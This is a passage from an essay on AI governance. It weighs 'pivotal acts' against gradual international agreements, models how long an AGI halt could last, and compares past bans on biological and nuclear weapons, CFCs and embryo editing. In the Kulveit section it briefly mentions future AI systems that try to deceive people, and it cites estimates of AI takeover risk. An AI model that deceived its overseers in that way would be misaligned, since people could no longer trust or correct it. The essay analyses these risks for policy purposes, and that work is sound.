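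An engineer in the same discussion made the point more concrete. Critch's network would disable the equipment with electromagnetic pulses. As far as the engineer knew, non-nuclear devices that produce such pulses still rely on explosive warheads, so the network would in effect fire missiles at suspicious computers. He asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China. Critch had said that his example needed many more details, and wanted readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work. Yudkowsky's complaint was still fair, because the amount of coercion depends on those details.

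The same complaint has less force against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which openly provides for sabotage and military strikes. If an AI persuaded governments to sign such a treaty, the plan would still involve coercion, but those governments would have agreed to the rules that others may enforce against them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection to Critch's first essay. He pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, although scientists have proposed rules for it and demonstrated how frightening it can be, and he asked why demonstrations of AI should work any better. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the harm that a laboratory does merely by intending to act alone, such as frightening its competitors. Wentworth replied that Critch had to compare the chances of success of acting alone and acting together, not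 just list the problems with acting alone. He thought that aiming to act alone made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

He was right that the comparison is what counts, but his estimate is very strong. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and no probability can exceed 100%, so he must have thought the joint approach had less than a 1% chance of success. The slow progress on gain-of-function research is a reason for pessimism, but it hardly justifies a figure that low.

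Another participant doubted that acting alone was easier. If a laboratory melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories. The laboratory would then need an AI that could defeat their armed forces or persuade their governments to cooperate. If it chose persuasion, it would face much the same task as Critch's institutions, but everyone would already have a reason to distrust it.

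### Whether many small changes can add up

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who compared AI safety with nuclear power plant safety, objects to pivotal acts for reasons beyond their secrecy or violence. He thinks most safety comes from many modest measures, though he accepts that heroism sometimes works and that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor. He also thinks the definition of a pivotal act discourages people from considering a process that would probably get another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year.

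In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit traces the disagreement to different expectations about how AI will develop. People who expect a sudden jump from weak systems to lethal ones tend to look for a decisive act. He expects intermediate systems, including some that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could learn from these, and each convincing example of deception would persuade more people. Persuasion would then be one of several "steering forces", along with incentives such as profit.

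Others share his preference for many measures. Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety concludes its discussion of complex systems by describing safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing, coordinated work and can't be solved once, the way a mathematical puzzle can. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) recommends the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which every layer of protection has holes but the layers together cover most of them. If five independent layers each stop only 80% of accidents, about one in 3,000 gets through all five.

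Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Kulveit and Critch that plans with many steps and many actors are harder to check, and that each addition is another place to fail. He is also right, because extra parts help only if they can make up for one another's failures. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. In a treaty, spies and inspectors can make up for each other, since either may catch a cheat the other missed. But persuading the leaders, passing the laws and enforcing them must all succeed for the treaty to work.

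If Kulveit's yearly 20% meant that a fifth of the remaining unconvinced developers changed their minds each year, about 11% would still be unconvinced after ten years. Such a large change in the profession might win political support for a ban, but it would not be enough if everyone's safety depended on each developer's voluntary restraint.

Neither man wanted to forbid the other's approach. Bensinger estimated that if something did save the future, there was about a 2% to 5% chance it would be a pivotal process. Kulveit gave a similar figure for deliberately planned pivotal acts. Bensinger mainly wanted people to be able to discuss both approaches without embarrassment.

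In the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, its author, Raemon, allowed that a good plan might not need one all-or-nothing act. But he pointed out that many plans sound helpful without ever ending the acute risk period, and that many of them would still fail even if people carried them all out together. Kulveit agreed that it was worth asking what safe ending a plan implies, but still disputed the assumption that small changes generally don't add up.

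According to the head of CeSIA, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continued roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. He put it at about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. He now expects a smaller reduction, but his estimates still suggest that a set of political measures could make a very large difference even if no single conversation or law would.

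### What depends on the AI

A commenter on Critch's second essay asked whether a remark posted on LessWrong would be a pivotal act if it shifted the debate and, through a long series of consequences, led humanity to solve alignment. It might count in hindsight, but its author could not have known its effect when writing it, and thousands of similar remarks have no such effect. The term is meant to help people choose between plans, so whether it applies should depend on how much difference they can reasonably expect an action to make.

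Whether to call a treaty an act or a process is largely a matter of wording, because hundreds of institutions may spend years preparing it and a few leaders may sign it in one afternoon. Another commenter on the essay suggested arguing instead about particular outcomes and whether a proposed process could reach them.

The substantive questions about AI persuasion are whether any step needs an AI and whether all the steps together would end the danger. If human diplomats could convince the undecided president, the treaty might still save the world, but there would be no reason to wait for an AI before trying. If only an AI could find the experiment that changes the experts' minds, the value of its contribution would depend on what the later steps achieve.

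Suppose an AI raises the chance of persuading the necessary people from 5% to 80%. If the laws, inspections and enforcement that follow have a 50% chance of succeeding, the AI raises the overall chance of success from 2.5% to 40%. If they have only a 2% chance, the AI raises the overall chance from 0.1% to 1.6%, and its makers would do more good by working on the inspections.

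## How long an agreement would have to last

Suppose an AI persuades the necessary governments to halt AGI development, and they enforce the halt. If the agreement collapses eight years later, before anyone has learned to align AGI, the acute risk period starts again. Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, would not call such a delay pivotal.

One commenter replied that a delay can qualify as a pivotal act if somebody pairs it with a plan for using the time. If that plan would save the world as long as humanity survived six more years, a six-year delay would be enough. Otherwise, the delay must be able to last as long as the work takes. The commenter preferred an open-ended delay, because people who promise to do something very new within a set number of years are often wrong. Another commenter's plan was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. Raemon agreed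 that a delay needs a plan for using the time, but said that people who used the term "pivotal act" loosely hadn't supplied one and seemed surprised to hear that they had to.

The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that the value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and they differ mostly over numbers. The agreement has to last until there is a safe exit, which is a development that makes the agreement unnecessary, such as a reliable method of aligning AGI.

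### A race between the exit and the collapse

A simple illustrative model makes the word "durable" more exact. Suppose a safe exit arrives at a constant yearly rate s and the agreement collapses at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that the exit comes first is then s/(s + h).

If an exit arrives at a rate (s) of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years. An agreement that collapses at the same rate (h) has a 50% chance of lasting until the exit arrives. That chance rises to 83% if h is 1% and to 91% if h is 0.5%.

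Even keeping the risk of abandonment to 1% a year is demanding. In a country that changes its leader every five years, each new leader can have only a 5% chance of abandoning the agreement. An AI that convinced the president who signed it would not have directly convinced her successors.

The chance of reaching the exit also depends on the number of states that can break the agreement. If eight states each defect at a rate of 1% a year, h is 8% and the chance falls to 38%. This assumes that the states act independently and that a single defection ends the agreement. If the other members could stop three defections out of four, h would be 2% and the chance would rise to 71%.

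Some proposals instead fix the delay at T years. If there is no risk of early collapse, the chance that an exit arrives in time is 1 − e^(−sT). With s again at 5% a year, a ten-year delay gives a 39% chance, and a 90% chance requires a 46-year delay.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, describe a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend it without predicting it. A critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that individual authors give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%. If the risk is the same every year, h is about 6.5%. Combining the two formulas, the chance that an exit arrives within T years and before a collapse is

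s/(s + h) × (1 − e^(−(s+h)T)).

With s at 5% and T at ten years, this comes to 30%. Kokotajlo and colleagues could fairly object that 5% is too low for their plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full version of the scenario, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which should give alignment researchers much more to work with than a complete halt. But to have a 90% chance against that rate of collapse, they would need an exit to arrive at a rate of about 60% a year, or in less than two years on average. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, doesn't expect one that soon. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that people are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

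The model also overestimates an agreement's chances in one respect, because it treats s as known when nobody knows it. Suppose it is equally likely that researchers would solve alignment at a rate of 10% a year and that they would never solve it. The average is still 5%, but an agreement with h at 1% now has only a 45% chance of reaching an exit, because in half of the cases alignment is never solved.

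### What a collapse would leave behind

If an agreement collapses, the danger returns, but the world might still survive. An agreement should be compared with having none at all. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of surviving without an agreement, and the same chance after one collapses. An agreement with even odds of lasting until the exit would then raise the total chance of survival to 60% (50% plus 20% of the remaining 50%).

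But the world might be worse off after an agreement collapses than if it had never made one. David Manheim raised this worry in the discussion of *Comments on Manheim's “What's in a Pause?”*, a response to his contribution to a 2023 debate about pausing AI. If companies are confident that a pause will end after six months, he argued, they will keep building data centres, collecting data and inventing methods, then combine them all in larger models as soon as they can. He imagined someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of ordinary progress, but only 10% if a two-year pause is followed by 18 months of sudden progress. On those figures, the eight-state agreement would give humanity a 45% chance overall, slightly worse than no agreement, while an agreement with h at 1% would still give it 85%. Manheim was objecting to fragile pauses, and himself wanted an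 indefinite halt on larger models under global oversight.

The essay's author answered that if AGI is three years away, nobody will solve alignment in time, whether progress is smooth or sudden. In that case, even six extra months would be worth having, because governments could use them to arrange a pause of several decades. Manheim doubted that governments would move so fast. He wrote that they usually need years, and that a pause would delay the frightening evidence that might push them to act again.

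The damage from a collapse also depends on its cause. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could recover from each. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, and governments can strengthen weak enforcement. Chips that have spread widely are hard to recover. Better algorithms are almost impossible to take back, and so is a catastrophically dangerous model once trained, because no government can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. A political quarrel that suspends the agreement for a year might therefore do little lasting damage or as much as a permanent collapse, depending on what developers train that year.

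### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

So far we have assumed that the rate at which agreements collapse is constant. Under an agreement that limits computing power, that rate would probably rise, because a limit that is safe today may not be safe once developers can do more with fewer chips.

Suppose that governments limit training runs to a thousandth of the computing power at which they become dangerous. That margin would be gone once the computing power needed for a given ability had halved about ten times, which would take 6.6 years if it halves every 8 months and about 20 years if it halves every 24 months.

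The 8-month figure comes from Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares it with two other estimates that agree closely: Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year and a calculation of threefold progress a year from open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

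Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature, and its author's best guess is that the requirement now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The older studies largely left out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have become very important. Barnett quotes estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

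| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Source of the figure | Life of a thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Halving every 24 months (illustration) | 20 years |
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10 years |
| 2.8 times | Halving every 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 years |
| 60 times | High end of Barnett's range | 1.7 years |

These lifetimes make a large difference to whether even a politically very stable agreement lasts until an exit. With s at 5% and h at 1%, the chance of reaching an exit was 83%. That chance drops to 58% if the limit also fails for certain after 20 years, to 27% if it fails after 6.6 years, and to 14% if it fails after three years.

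Governments could lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve, but they would then also have to find and monitor smaller clusters of chips. Barnett notes that nobody could police such a limit if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He concludes that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do.

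A halt might slow the erosion even without such restrictions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more in larger training runs. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from training bigger models, a ban on bigger models would stop a good deal of it.

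This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions depend on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's author thinks much of the progress also came from better training data, including text that stronger models produce for weaker ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early language model that learned by imitating a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing power. A limit on training runs doesn't prevent weaker models from learning this way as long as the stronger models remain in use.

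Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the margin may already be smaller than many people assumed. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, cited the company's disclosure that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often considerably less. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have taken more. But 10²⁶ is only a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty. If the computation needed to train a model of that ability kept falling tenfold a year, developers could train one under the ceiling after two years. If it fell threefold a year, that would take a little over four years. backslashN was especially worried about *AI 2040*, because its plan to publish all research depends on there being no unmonitored cluster large enough to use that research.

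Limits based on something other than computing power would also let some progress through. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that the measure ignores the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap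 on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these estimates describe research done mainly by people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that AI may take over algorithmic research relatively early, and that the computing power needed for a given ability could then fall even faster.

This has started to happen. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible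 range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

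How long a compute limit lasts depends more on the speed of software progress than on the speed of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two differ. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they use it better. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if each had contributed half of the earlier progress, software's contribution would have to triple, because computing power would still grow at its old pace. A thousandfold margin that lasts 6.3 years at the traditional rate of threefold a year would then last only 2.1 to 2.5 years.

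A halt would take away some of this advantage. Cotra treats researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments as about equally important, so progress depends on the square root of each. On that assumption, a secret project with a hundredth of a leading laboratory's computing power for experiments, but with AIs that made its researchers ten times as productive, would improve its software about a third as fast as that laboratory did without AI (√(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32). That is much slower than Anthropic's current pace, but still fast enough to erode a limit over a couple of decades.

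The timing of an agreement matters as well as its length. Governments can keep track of a few thousand human researchers, but not of copies of an AI. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. If governments halt development after someone has trained an AI that can do the research by itself, limiting training is no longer enough, and they also have to monitor how people use chips everywhere.

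### Possible safe exits

In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes two ways to use a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People could develop technologies that prepare them for superintelligence, such as alignment or enhanced human intelligence, or they could "fortify" the pause so that it lasts indefinitely. A fortified pause has no planned end, so how long it lasts depends on h, the yearly chance that it collapses. Even if h were 1%, the pause would have a 50% chance of collapsing within 69 years.

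Alignment research is the most direct way out of a halt, but a halt could slow it down. Some people think alignment researchers can't get much further without more capable AIs to study. This would be a reason to pause at the right moment, although one commenter who reported this view in the 2023 debate thought that moment had probably already passed. Alexander describes a fallback if the world fails to agree on a pause, in which the leading companies stop just short of superintelligence and use their remaining lead for alignment research with very advanced AIs. He calls this dangerous and considers it second best, but it would give researchers systems to work with that they would never have under a strict halt.

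Alignment research can also reveal how to make AI more capable. *Comments on Manheim's “What's in a Pause?”* predicts that any research that solves alignment will eventually do this, and concludes that a long halt can't exempt all alignment work. The people enforcing the halt would have to decide which safety research was too dangerous to allow.

In the model, the chance of reaching an exit depends only on the ratio of s, the pace of research, to h, the risk of collapse. A restriction is therefore worthwhile if it reduces h by a larger factor than s. Suppose that both rates start at 5% and a ban on risky alignment research halves s. If the ban also cuts h to 1%, the chance of reaching an exit rises from 50% to 71%. If it cuts h only to 3%, the chance falls to 45%.

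**Human enhancement**, the exit that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, takes time, and the enhanced people would still have to solve alignment. If the method worked only on embryos, it wouldn't help until the children had grown up and learned the field, which might take 25 years. An agreement has a 78% chance of lasting that long if h is 1%, but only a 29% chance if h is 5%. Enhancing adults would be faster, if someone found a way to do it.

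**Brain emulation**, as in Arbital's example of the fifty copied researchers, could be by far the quickest way out of a halt once somebody had built the scanner. But in that example an AI builds the scanner, and under a halt people would have to invent it themselves. The copies would also need a lot of computing power, and inspectors would have to be sure that a data centre running them wasn't training an AGI.

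The rate of each of these exits is unknown, and 5% a year is only a convenient number. Scher and colleagues allow for a halt that could last decades. If a halt does need to last that long, a ten-year agreement would be useful mainly as a first step towards a longer one.

### Whether AI could keep an agreement in force

People die, lose elections and change their minds, so any agreement that depends on them has some yearly risk of collapse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of that risk. Its goals are digital, so institutions could store many identical copies, compare them and correct errors. They argue that institutions like this could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years if they faced no serious rival. An agreement enforced by such institutions would have an h close to zero.

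Making an agreement last this way requires an aligned AGI, but the halt only needs to last until someone has one. And if the AGI's makers had written a bad agreement into it or misjudged its goals, the mistake would last as long as a good agreement would.

Weaker AI could still help human inspectors by searching satellite images for hidden data centres, tracing chip shipments, or comparing a company's records with its electricity use. It could also explain to each new president why her predecessor signed. If such help cut the yearly risk of collapse from 2% to 1%, it would raise the chance of reaching an exit from 71% to 83%.

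## How well past bans on buildable technologies have held

An agreement to halt AGI might have to last for decades while people still had the knowledge and many of the chips needed to break it. Governments and scientists have tried to hold back other technologies that people knew how to make, including biological and nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and edited human embryos. Some of these bans have lasted and others have not. An agreement can therefore survive while people are able to break it, but a signed promise alone is not enough.

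### Gain-of-function research

In 2022, Wentworth reminded Critch that the world hadn't banned gain-of-function research. He added that the analogy with AI wasn't a great one, but his reasons make the argument stronger, because he considered gain-of-function research a much easier problem. People know what a plague looks like and why to fear it, whereas he thinks the central dangers of AI are hard to notice. He also saw no giant economic incentive to make viruses more dangerous. Another commenter told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. A third saw a difference that favoured a ban on AI, because an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten states themselves, while a pathogen mainly threatens people. Someone replied that COVID-19 had put plenty of strain on both the American and Chinese states.

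The United States has since moved slowly toward a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the public debate to 2011 and two government-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but didn't spread easily between people, and the researchers were studying how it might become able to. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments of this kind. Officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects they thought the pause covered.

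The US pause on funding gain-of-function research was much narrower than a ban. It applied only to federal money and, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), only to work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky project, but only one department ever set up such a review.

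People also disagreed about which experiments the pause covered. In a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, partly funded by the NIH, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus bind to its host, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into another bat coronavirus. Critics said the pause should have applied. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers hadn't enhanced it, and the NIH reportedly concluded that the work fell outside the rules. A ban on "dangerous AI" would invite similar disputes, which is a good reason to write limits as numbers of computing operations, even if the numbers are guesses.

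The government wrote stricter rules in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and encourages every other country to end such research too. Scientists who fail to recognise and report this work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Detection depends largely on scientists' own declarations, though a review body may audit up to a quarter of those that declare a project harmless. According to a footnote,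 stopping all American organisations would take further legislation. By one estimate, the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

After fifteen years of alarm and a pandemic, one country, the United States, has banned federal funding for gain-of-function research, but there is no treaty. This supports Wentworth's pessimism about speed. It is weaker evidence about whether a worldwide ban would hold, because nobody has tried one. Experts still disagree about whether the research does more harm than good. Its supporters think it helps them anticipate how viruses will mutate and prepare vaccines. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the new policy could weaken the response to future outbreaks. An AI that settled this disagreement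 would remove one obstacle to a ban, but it couldn't inspect laboratories to enforce one.

### Biological weapons

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was one of those who argued against such weapons. He advised Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was then Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson's role is a fairly close precedent for an adviser helping to convince a president.

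Britain then proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were on standby for war and could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

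Part of the pressure for the expansion came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that biologists appealed to military needs to bring genetic engineering into the country. Governments enforcing an AGI halt could face similar pressure, because the experts best able to advise them would often be people whose careers the halt had interrupted.

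The Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fourteen years before outsiders got clear evidence of it, in October 1989, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Outsiders had some grounds for suspicion before then. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

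Exposure didn't end the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he kept the officers who had run it. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, then let the negotiations drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

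Without inspections, a government that complies with a ban can't easily prove it. For a time, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow a false story that the United States still had a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced Soviet decisions. But if Soviet leaders had believed the story, the treaty would not have let them send inspectors to check it.

The treaty still has no verification system. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, note that major powers blocked one in 2001. A working group in Geneva still had verification on its agenda in August 2026. In 2025, the American government said that North Korea had a dedicated national programme to develop biological weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

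Most countries with advanced biology don't appear to have biological weapons. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to this, because such weapons are difficult to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet case shows that a great power can sign a ban, run a huge illegal programme for years and suffer little for it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory.

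In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to build nuclear weapons. If the total is 40 and includes today's nine nuclear-armed countries, the other 31, or 78%, have held back.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is only one reason more countries have not built nuclear weapons. American protection gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Getting the materials is also a serious obstacle. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes large industrial plants that inspectors and satellites have a reasonable chance of finding.

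Inspectors have not always found secret nuclear weapons programmes in time. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers. Governments have sometimes used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Nobody bombed North Korea, which could have shelled Seoul in reply. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

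Four countries have built their first bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. That is about one every fourteen years, which is a good record for nuclear weapons. But an AGI halt with the same record would fail if one builder were enough to destroy the world. Its yearly collapse rate h would be about 7%, and a safe exit that arrives at a rate of 5% a year would come first only 41% of the time. Only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a bomb. Counting only that failure over the 56 years, h would be less than 2%, and the exit would come first 74% of the time. The treaty's members have therefore had a much better record than the world as a whole, but that would not protect anyone from an AGI built by a country that had never joined.

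### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful ban on something that people still know how to make. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped producing nearly all the chemicals it covers. Manufacturers had substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

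The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. Campaigners who approached foam manufacturers in China found several using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019, another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by the end of that year global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

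Some violators of the CFC-11 ban escaped notice for several years. But the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the planet, so a monitoring station on a Hawaiian mountain can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong. A secret AI training run emits no such gas, and although it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, someone has to look at the right building to notice.

The delay also did limited damage, because the illegal emissions only slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery, which continued once they stopped. A treaty that allows several years to find and correct a violation works well when damage builds up gradually.

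### Edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. This is called germline editing, because the children can pass the changes on to their own children. No worldwide treaty forbade it, but in 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

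Other scientists condemned He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born. In the next few years, no other scientist announced such a birth, although the editing tools are cheap and many laboratories have the skill. Professional disapproval, the threat of prison and weak demand probably explain much of this. Demand is weak because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. The restraint may now be weakening. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

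A strong professional norm seems to have restrained nearly everyone, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a technology by changing experts' minds. But He Jiankui is also a good example of the unpersuaded optimist in Yudkowsky's argument, since he meant no harm and believed he was helping families. Most of his colleagues learned what he had done only after the twins were born, when a journalist found documents about the trial and He went public. They might have found out much later if he had wanted to keep it secret.

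### Landmines and the decline of inspections

Public persuasion played a large part in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and its leading campaigners won the Nobel Peace Prize. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed over 50 million stored mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty required only six months' notice, so all five had left by February 2026. Ukraine, which couldn't withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending its obligations.

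After Russia invaded Ukraine, its neighbours wanted every weapon that might slow an attack. The five hadn't been caught cheating, and nobody had refuted the campaigners' case that mines kill and maim civilians long after a war ends. A government in an AGI halt might likewise still believe in the danger but come to fear a rival more. Unlike mines, a misaligned AGI would kill the people who built it too. But this would keep a government in the agreement only if it doubted that its own scientists could control an AGI, and a frightened government might be tempted to trust them.

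Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Others provide for consultation or self-reporting, and the strictest let an independent body check compliance. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s, and have since abandoned some of the old ones. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues argue that states accept inspections when they have a lot to lose from undetected cheating and still trust each other enough to negotiate. An AI that convinced two governments that AGI would kill them could make them fear undetected cheating, but building trust between them might be harder.

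Wan and colleagues also praise the talks that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Countries tired of vetoes set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let campaign groups take part, and 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not. Wan and colleagues think such a treaty can still make a weapon disreputable, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. This approach would be a poor way to stop AGI, because the countries most likely to build it are also the most likely to stay out of the treaty.

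### What treaties achieve on average

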